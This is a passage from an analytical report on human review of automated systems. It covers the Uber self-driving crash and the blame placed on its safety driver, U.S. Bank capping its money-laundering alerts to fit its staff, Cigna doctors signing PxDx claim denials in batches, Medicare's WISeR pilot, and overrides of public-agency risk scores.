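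In 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars while supervising them, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to pursue only full automation. Companies still use safety drivers to test new systems, but some now also run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Remote assistants advise those cars when the software requests help. Their job is closer to answering sepsis alerts than to watching a road, which should make it easier to stay attentive. But this arrangement depends on the software detecting when it needs help, and in Tempe the first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

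### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The local county attorney's office had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign, so it referred the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). In March 2019 that county's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The case then went back to the Phoenix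 area for a decision about the driver (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that safety campaigners objected to the charge because it left out her employer, the carmaker and the designer of a dangerous road. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

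Uber paid settlements to Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and laid off nearly 300 people in Tempe, but no criminal court examined its decisions about braking and staffing. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether it is reasonable to expect a person to take over instantly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, raises that question about her case.

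### The moral crumple zone

Before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish had named this pattern in a preprint, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016). The term refers to a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, which can happen without anyone intending it.

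The final version of the paper, Elish (2019), relies mainly on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored problems with clogged filters for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error.

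In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and the warning came back whenever he began to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died. News coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part on other planes.

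Elish also describes a case where the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians had no way to detect the fault, and partly because investigators had already spent months investigating the causes when the story became public. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

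Her claim is about how people perceive blame, especially in the United States, not about legal liability. A few chosen accidents can show that people misplace blame in this way, but not how often. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) gives her some support. In this experiment, people read about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. They put more blame on whichever had made an error when only one had, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would.

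Both made errors in Tempe, so the experiment fits the case well. Elish's historical cases fit less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at their instruments and got misleading information, whereas Vasquez could see the road, could brake at any time and was clearly forbidden to use a phone. Even Flavio Beltran, a driver Uber fired over a photo, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his. Public attention also moved from Uber to Vasquez after police released the streaming records, so some of the blame was based on evidence of what she had done.

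There is also a good argument that somebody must be held accountable for a death. A driver who knows nobody will hold her responsible has less reason to put the phone away. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way, but those people can include managers and engineers. Punishment can deter a driver from starting a television show, but it is much less likely to stop an attentive driver from missing a rare hazard after three hours on the same loop.

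It therefore seems fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible. The crumple zone idea is more convincing as an account of how the blame that others deserved also fell on Vasquez. Uber had removed the second person from the car, disabled Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own system's braking and watched few of the recordings. Vasquez controlled none of those decisions.

### Responsibility without control

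In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed a model of why some jobs wear people out, based on the demands of the job and the control workers have over it. Demands include pace, workload and conflicting instructions. Control, which he called decision latitude, is how far workers can use their skills and decide how to do the job. Karasek expected the most strain in jobs with high demands and low control. A surgeon may have very high demands but also a lot of control, so the same pressure should do less harm.

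Petra's job looks high-strain on this model. She can overturn any refusal, but she has no control over how many arrive or what mistakes the software makes. Similarly, a safety driver has full control of the brake but almost no control over the route or the software.

Karasek's model doesn't include blame as a separate factor. To apply it here, we have to make the plausible inference that expecting blame raises the demands of a job, because the reviewer must guard against mistakes she didn't make and can't predict.

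Other parts of the chain have better evidence. Studies of many occupations have linked high demands and low control to distress, though researchers disagree about whether control reduces the effect of demands. For reviewers and similar workers, Warm and colleagues found that vigilance tasks cause stress, and workload has been linked to burnout among intensive-care nurses. Neither finding isolates the effect of being responsible for a system one can't change.

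The Uber drivers also fit the theory poorly, because many of those who spoke to Wired took pride in being the person who prevented crashes. Responsibility may help make a dull job worth doing, at least until something goes wrong. After the crash, Vasquez stayed in a series of motels to avoid reporters, and she says a fast-food restaurant told her to reapply once her legal problems had settled down. But one person's experience of blame after a death doesn't show whether the prospect of blame strains people who review systems every day.

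### Whether blame makes reviewers agree, override or leave

Fear of blame could make a reviewer more or less likely to follow the AI, depending on which mistake other people are likely to notice. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI was wrong.

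A radiologist who knew this might start to agree with flags she would otherwise have dismissed, and more healthy patients would then have further tests. The experiment measured how members of the public judge a written case, without a real trial, so it didn't test whether radiologists would behave this way.

Suppose Petra wants only to avoid blame. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that a refusal is wrong. If she confirms a wrong refusal, she gets an amount of blame *C*. If she overturns a sound one, she gets an amount *V*. She should overturn the refusal only if *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *V*, which means:

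*p* > *V* ÷ (*C* + *V*)

If both mistakes bring equal blame, she should overturn any refusal that is more likely wrong than right. But *V* is probably larger than *C*, because when she approves a borrower who then defaults, the file shows that she ignored the program's advice, whereas most wrongly refused applicants never find out. If *V* is four times *C*, she needs to be more than 80% sure the program is wrong before she overturns a refusal. She might read every file carefully and still uphold most of the wrong refusals. Legal protection for reviewers who override in good faith would lower *V* and make her more willing to act on what she finds.

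A safety driver has the opposite incentive. An unnecessary takeover takes a few seconds and a note on the tablet, while overlooking a pedestrian may lead to prosecution. If failing to act before a crash brings 99 times as much blame as an unnecessary takeover, a driver trying to minimize blame should take over whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1%. Fear of blame should therefore make an attentive driver override too often. It won't make a driver who is looking at a phone take over, because she doesn't know there is a decision to make.

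It is harder to say whether fear of blame makes people leave. Uber laid off its Tempe drivers two months after the crash, so nobody can know how many would have quit once they saw what happened to Vasquez. Some might have decided that $24 an hour wasn't worth the risk of a felony charge. Others blamed her and may have felt sure they would never do the same. Companies that still employ safety drivers could ask those who resign why they are leaving.

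## Bank staff investigating money-laundering alerts

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Banks have to look for it and report it, a duty that in the United States comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Nobody can read every transaction, so software flags suspicious ones and people investigate them. At least one large American bank was already using such software in 2004. The investigators work at desks in a bank, so their job is closer to Petra's than jobs in moderation, medicine or driving are.

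Nineteen large American banks had more than 14,000 staff working on anti-money-laundering rules and reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017, according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks.

### From a transaction to a report

The software compares transactions with a set of rules, often called scenarios. One might flag cash deposits just under $10,000, because American banks must report cash transactions above that amount. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank with 70 to 100 scenarios. A transaction that matches a scenario produces an alert, which stays in a database until somebody looks at it.

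In the first review, an analyst checks for an obvious innocent explanation and closes the alert if there is one. Otherwise an investigator reviews the customer's other transactions and what the bank knows about the customer's business, and may ask the branch for an explanation. If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, even if the investigator can't prove a crime.

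The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* about US Bancorp describes how one alert went through this process. In April 2011 the software at the company's main subsidiary, U.S. Bank, flagged cash withdrawals by the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business through the bank. An analyst looked at about three months of activity, found 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000 and sent questions to the branch. A branch employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst passed the questions to another division but, with a 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert before getting an answer. The bank filed no report. Six years later a New York court convicted Tucker of racketeering and money laundering.

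This analyst asked good questions and so wasn't rubber-stamping in the usual sense. But the deadline and a colleague's wish to keep the customer were enough to make the review ineffective.

### How many alerts are false

The usual estimate is that 90% or more of alerts are false. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* puts the share at over 90%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says it can exceed 98%, but both took their numbers from earlier publications. The Bank Policy Institute's survey allows a rough check. The institute's members filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports from 16 million alerts, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. The institute campaigns for lighter rules, and one report can cover several alerts, so the share of useful alerts may be somewhat higher than 4%.

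None of these figures measures the share of alerts that involved actual money laundering (the positive predictive value), because nobody knows which customers were laundering money. A report records only a suspicion, and a closed alert doesn't show that the customer was innocent. Bank investigators seldom find out whether they were right. Among the surveyed banks that kept records, law enforcement followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of reports, although the police can use a report without contacting the bank.

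Fear of blame also affects how many alerts become reports. Court (2026), the institute's general counsel, told Congress in *Testimony of John Court* that banks have a strong incentive to file too many reports because they face penalties for those they fail to file. Like Petra when she overturns a refusal, an investigator risks more blame by dismissing an alert than by accepting the software's judgment, and so has a reason to report even weak suspicions.

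### The US Bancorp case

In 2018 US Bancorp accepted the Justice Department's account as accurate in an agreement that deferred prosecution, so the facts are better established than most of the moderators' allegations against Meta and Sama.

U.S. Bank's software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and separately ran 22 rules. When installing the software in 2004, the bank followed the vendor's advice and set the scoring to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, which would not rise even if suspicious payments doubled. It lowered this cap from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. It also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, its wire-transfer report flagged over 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

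For much of this period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. As early as 2005, a document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and asked to discuss hiring. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

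The bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions, because its staff regularly investigated a sample that had fallen just below the cut-off. By October 2009, 17 of 47 had led to a suspicious activity report, which is 36% (misstated as 26% in the officer's memo). Over the year to November 2011, the rate averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules that staff tested. The comparison with the industry's 4 reports per 100 alerts is rough, but U.S. Bank was evidently ignoring cases that were much more likely to lead to a report than the average alert.

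The committee that set the cut-offs wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts, so in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The employee who wrote the minutes gave a different reason, that most of these customers would eventually cross the cut-off. In the small sample behind that claim, fewer than half had done so. The employee left out the staff shortage partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see the minutes. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned the bank not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff.

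A new officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly limit on scored alerts. The bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds chosen to still produce about 500 alerts a month.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes another limit. After an alert on an account, the software blocked further alerts on that account from the bank's rules for 90 days, however suspicious the later activity was. A review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. Hospitals take a similar risk when they mute repeated sepsis alerts, though they mute them for hours, not months.

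The OCC later required the bank to re-examine six months of transactions without the old limits. This produced another 24,179 alerts, or about six per working day for each member of a team of 30. The bank filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719 million, and FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports to the suppressed alerts.

The Justice Department obtained a forfeiture of $528 million, the OCC announced a penalty of $75 million, and FinCEN announced one of $185 million, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). The total was $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The three figures add up to more than that because the agencies counted some of the same payments. By then the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

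In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Authorities penalized the bank and LaFontaine but not the investigators, whereas in Tempe prosecutors charged the driver and none of the managers who had designed her job.

### Fitting the alerts to the staff

U.S. Bank had too few staff to review its money-laundering alerts, so it reduced the number of alerts until its existing staff could handle them. An organisation with too few reviewers can also let a backlog grow or make people work faster.

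Dropped alerts are harder for outsiders to notice than a backlog or a two-minute review. Investigators may have plenty of time for each alert they receive, and the share of alerts that lead to reports will probably rise because the software drops the lowest scores first. The review team can look better on both measures while the bank misses more crime. A regulator who checks only how carefully staff handled the alerts they received would find nothing wrong.

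Limiting alerts can be reasonable, because some rules produce far more than anyone could review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which simple rules would generate about 533,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, a company would need almost 30,000 analysts. In the same scenario, a machine-learning model would generate about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts.

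Every bank therefore has to set a threshold for which alerts it investigates, and staff costs will influence that choice. U.S. Bank's more serious failure was that it learned its threshold was in the wrong place and then stopped testing below it. Such testing costs little, since 47 investigations were enough to show that the bank was missing a lot of suspicious activity, though not exactly how much.

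The American regulator FinCEN also wrote that appointing a responsible officer isn't enough if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. Article 26 of the AI Act mentions authority and support but not time. A court could interpret "support" to include time, and the U.S. Bank case would be a useful example for anyone arguing that it should.

### Caseloads, backlogs and turnover

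Reliable figures on investigators' workloads are scarce. The banks in the 2017 survey reviewed about 1,140 alerts a year for each compliance employee, or around five per working day. Many of those employees did other work, so the people who reviewed alerts must have averaged more than that. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a paper on software that finds accounts used to move criminal money, describes a team of three analysts who received 302 alerts in a month, which is also about five per person per working day.

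The number of alerts is a poor measure of workload, however, because an analyst can close one in minutes while another takes days. In a Bank Policy Institute survey, suspicious activity reports took an average of 21.41 hours each, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The institute has an interest in a high figure, but FinCEN's estimate excludes the work of reviewing alerts before a report. If the survey figure is right, U.S. Bank's 2,121 late reports alone represented about 45,000 hours of work, or six months' work for 44 people, more than the bank had on its whole team.

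The evidence on backlogs is mostly anecdotal. In January 2013, U.S. Bank staff discussed having too few investigators for the number of alerts, which they blamed on an "inability to get job offers approved". The number of outstanding alerts had grown significantly in about two months, but the Justice Department doesn't give a figure.

FinCEN found that U.S. Bank often struggled to keep its staff. Human resources and compliance employees complained that the bank paid investigators below the market rate and that competitors were poaching them. Investigators who left for the same job at another bank presumably didn't leave because of the work itself, and higher pay might have kept them, as it probably did with San Francisco's airport screeners. Neither agency calculated a turnover rate.

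There is even less evidence on burnout. The regulators' findings describe an overstretched team but don't measure its health, and the trade-group survey counts only staff, alerts and reports. Investigators might well develop alert fatigue when more than nine alerts in ten are false, but the studies of hospital staff can't show how common it is in banks. A bank could measure burnout cheaply by giving its investigators a standard questionnaire each year, then comparing the scores of those who later leave with the scores of those who stay.

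### Meaningful human intervention in EU law

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets them make decisions through automated processes, including AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions about customers:

- whether to start, refuse or continue a business relationship;
- whether to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone;
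- whether to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

Customers can also get an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a suspicious activity report. The article doesn't define "meaningful" or set a minimum time for the review.

Closing an alert isn't on the list of decisions that require human intervention. A person will have to intervene when a program wrongly recommends closing a customer's account, but may not have to when it wrongly dismisses an alert about a money launderer. This makes sense as protection for customers, since a dismissed alert does them no harm, but it does much less to ensure that banks catch criminals. Article 69 requires banks to assess transactions and report suspicions, but doesn't require a person to carry out every assessment.

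Article 77 should make dismissals easier to check because it requires banks to keep a record of each assessment, even if they file no report, normally for five years after the customer relationship ends. Court notes that FinCEN, by contrast, clarified in October 2025 that US banks need not document a decision not to file. This saves investigators time but makes it harder to discover later that someone was closing alerts without reading them.

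Between June and September, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), consulted on draft guidelines for monitoring business relationships. The compliance vendor Zyphe quotes the draft as allowing AI with "effective human oversight, where needed", which leaves banks room to argue about where oversight is needed. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

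### AI that closes or ranks alerts

Banks can use a model to suppress low-scoring alerts, so that investigators never see them, or to rank alerts, so that investigators start with the most suspicious. Ranking keeps every alert on the list, but if the team never gets to the bottom, the lowest-ranked alerts go uninvestigated, as some did under U.S. Bank's cap.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) tested a model for suppressing false alerts on data from a real bank. The model removed 80% of false alerts and kept just over 90% of the correct ones. If a bank had 1,000 alerts, of which 40 were correct, the model would leave 192 false alerts and about 36 correct ones, losing about four correct alerts. The queue would shrink by more than three-quarters, and the share of alerts that were correct would rise from 4% to 16%. *Tracking financial crime through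 code and law* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a test at the Norwegian bank DNB, where a model halved the number of manual reviews and detected 80% of suspicious cases.

More accurate alerts don't necessarily reduce analysts' work. In the one-month trial with three analysts, the share of useful alerts rose from 61% to 89%, but the monthly total also rose, from 211 to 302. False alerts fell from about 82 to 33, while useful alerts, which need a proper investigation, more than doubled from about 129 to 269. The analysts liked the short explanations that a language model wrote for each alert and said they made the first review easier. The explanations may also have made the analysts more inclined to agree with the software. If the analysts' own verdicts determined which alerts counted as useful, some of the improvement could be due to automation bias.

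Other systems do part of the investigation. Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* that the Omaha bank FNBO says AI agents halve the time it takes to research an alert. These agents are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The figure is the bank's own, and a faster investigation isn't necessarily as thorough. Court complains that American banks often have to keep their old monitoring system running alongside new software, which could cancel some of the savings.

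*Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* (Karataev, 2026) argues that as software takes over the searching, success depends more on recognising when its output shouldn't be trusted. The job could become more interesting for investigators, because they would see fewer hopeless alerts and spend more time on difficult ones. But someone also has to check the alerts the model closed. In the example above, the model closes 772 alerts, four of them wrongly, so a checker would read about 190 files for each mistake. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people will be bad at finding those mistakes, and a manager short of staff will be tempted to cut the checking first.

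## Doctors signing insurance denials in seconds

Many suspicious transactions at U.S. Bank never reached investigators because the bank had too few people to review them. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna did sign off on every case assigned to them, but former employees say the doctors did so without reading the patients' files.

American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider not "medically necessary", but many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on those grounds. At Cigna, doctors called medical directors do this. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that some of these doctors spent about a second on each refusal.

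### How PxDx worked

In an ordinary review, a nurse screened the claim and a medical director decided it. Refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for inexpensive tests without question. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, worked with his team on a cheaper method. They listed tests and treatments together with the diagnoses that justified each one. Cigna called the list PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", and used it as follows:

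1. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the codes with the list and pays the bill if they match.
3. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a batch of refusals electronically, without opening the patients' files.

"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at Petra's pace of two minutes per file.

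One of the refusals was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer sided with him, and Cigna eventually paid.

The savings depended on doctors not reading the files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve damage test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test and estimated that the change would produce over 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

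### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

In a press release, Cigna (2023) said the media had misrepresented a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It said that nobody is denied care, because the check happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

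Fast payment is a real benefit, but the 94% figure describes claims that no doctor needed to review, and the dispute is about the other 6%. Cigna had paid every claim for the nerve test before adding it to the list, so adding it can't have been a way to approve more of those claims.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide medical necessity, because medical directors approved the denials. The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading of its plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plans' plain language. He also thought that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee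 the algorithm.

That ruling decided whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume the patients' account of the reviews was true. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because Cigna had provided evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

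Another patient left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can go ahead as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The judge's reasoning is useful to anyone challenging a token review, but how Cigna's doctors worked is still in dispute.

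### Tired reviewers and empty reviews

If the former employees are right, the doctors who signed PxDx refusals had no patient records in front of them, so an extra ten minutes wouldn't have told them whether van Terheyden needed his test. A break or a smaller quota might help Petra if she skims her last 50 files because she is tired, but neither would have helped these doctors. They were qualified to judge and may not have been tired or biased towards the software, but even a doctor who distrusted the list would have had little to check it against.

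The employer designed this rubber-stamping. A licensed doctor signed each refusal, which met the legal requirement in form, but the process did not require the doctor to read the case. An inspector could often use time stamps to tell this apart from fatigue, because tired reviewers may start the day carefully and speed up, whereas someone signing in batches will be fast from the first case. The inspector could also check whether the reviewer's screen shows enough information to reach a different decision.

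The best defence of PxDx is that comparing codes with a list requires no judgment, so a doctor who read the file would seldom add anything. That may be true of many claims. Muney also says the system only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. But van Terheyden's case shows that a list can be wrong about a particular patient. If Cigna thought a doctor's judgment was unnecessary, it could have argued for a law letting software refuse such claims openly. A letter signed by a doctor suggests to patients that a doctor has considered their case.

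This job is probably easy to staff, mainly because it needs so few people. Three medical directors handled roughly 264,000 of the refusals in those two months. The busiest handled 121,000, which at the average speed would have taken about an hour per working day. Muney said reviewing each refusal manually would have meant hiring many more doctors. A replacement would need a medical licence but little experience of the cases, so turnover would do less damage than it does among airport screeners or bank investigators.

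It is less clear whether doctors like the work. One of the three had been at Cigna for over 30 years, but he joined long before PxDx existed and presumably had other duties. Two former Cigna doctors called the system unfair to patients, and one said it was "very frustrating". Medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and their names appeared on the letters. A doctor who cares about using her training might leave such a job sooner than she would leave a demanding one, but ProPublica's report includes no turnover figures to test this.

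### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Before SB 1120, California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The patients suing Cigna rely on this older rule. SB 1120, which became law in September 2024, is more specific about the clinician's duties. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must decide by reviewing the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

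PxDx, as former employees describe it, would be hard to reconcile with SB 1120. Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting technology and doesn't use algorithms or AI, but the law also covers any "other software tool". It applies to reviews after treatment too. Insurers must let regulators inspect their software. A refusal sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which gives reviewers some reason to know why they refused a claim.

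SB 1120's section on health plans sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and it doesn't restrict how insurers pay or reward reviewers. Its only time limits are deadlines for the insurer, such as 72 hours for urgent requests and five business days for most others. The deadlines protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few clinicians could meet them by making each review shorter.

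Washington, Texas and Arizona also prohibit AI alone from refusing care as medically unnecessary, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. If a law says only that, an insurer could try to comply by adding a clinician's signature. California's wording is stronger because it specifies what the clinician has to consider.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

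Medicare is federal health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need advance approval for certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, that Medicare thinks often do patients little good. Six technology companies handle the requests and can use AI. This review happens before treatment, unlike PxDx, so a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care.

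CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says a licensed clinician must review every refusal to confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. But the companies earn a percentage of the savings from requests that never lead to a paid claim, according to terms quoted in PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, so a company can still profit if a patient gives up after a wrong refusal.

CMS has tried to counter this incentive. It audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate ones and can remove a company that makes too many, according to a question-and-answer sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review. How well this works depends on how many refusals CMS audits and how many doctors resubmit.

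In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to Washington Post figures reported by Healthcare Dive. So out of every 100 requests, human reviewers approved about 22 of the 38 that had not passed initially. They changed more than half of those outcomes, so they were clearly not just signing batches. The figures don't show whether the remaining 16 refusals were right, and they come from one state early in the pilot.

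Elsewhere the start was poor. One company, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF sued to obtain. In March CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. CMS also found 459 cases at another company, Genzeon, still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days when the limit was three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for some procedures that used to be completed in about two. Hospitals said they had added staff to handle the paperwork, so part of the staffing burden fell on the organisations under review.

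In its first six months, the pilot reduced spinal steroid injections by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to a study summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The fall could mean that fewer people had useless procedures, that patients went without help they needed, or both. It doesn't show how carefully the clinicians reviewed requests, because some doctors may have stopped submitting them.

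### What appeals can show

Insurers and their critics both use appeals as evidence about the first review. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. ProPublica reported that Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to Cigna citing figures that showed about 80% of appeals against refusals of advance approval succeeded. She thought a similar rate for PxDx would suggest that patients were paying for care their insurance should have covered.

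Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 40 refusals were wrong, but nobody has checked the other 950. The first review could have been anywhere from 1% accurate, if all 950 were wrong, to 96% accurate, if they were all right. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be estimated from the 80% success rate alone, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Many others with good cases may pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble.

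A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, since the treating doctor may have corrected a code or sent new records. A refusal may still be wrong if an appeal fails. Another Cigna doctor rejected van Terheyden's first appeal, and he won only when someone outside the company looked at his records.

Appeals are even less informative about WISeR. When a procedure is refused in advance, a formal appeal is possible only if the doctor performs it anyway and bills Medicare (DLA Piper, 2026). Few doctors will want to risk not being paid, so most corrections will probably come through resubmissions, and the appeal figures won't include patients who give up.

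Appeals can still reveal particular faults. If nearly everyone who appeals a refused vitamin D test wins, the insurer should look at its rule for that test. But to measure the quality of first review, an insurer or regulator would have to take a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and give independent clinicians the full files and enough time to read them.

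## Caseworkers and police officers reviewing risk scores

Officials who review risk scores for public agencies usually know more about a case than Cigna's doctors reportedly did, because they have interviewed the person or taken a call about the case. In three such systems, officials overrode the program at very different rates. Job counsellors in Poland changed about 1 in 170 of the program's classifications. Police in Spain changed about 1 in 20 risk scores for partner violence. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected a third of the program's strongest recommendations.

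### Unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019 Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a counsellor interviewed each person and chose answers from a fixed list. The program combined these with existing records, such as age and education, and gave points for each of 24 items. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training and support. Those in profile III, about a third of the total, could get hardly any, and they had no right of appeal.

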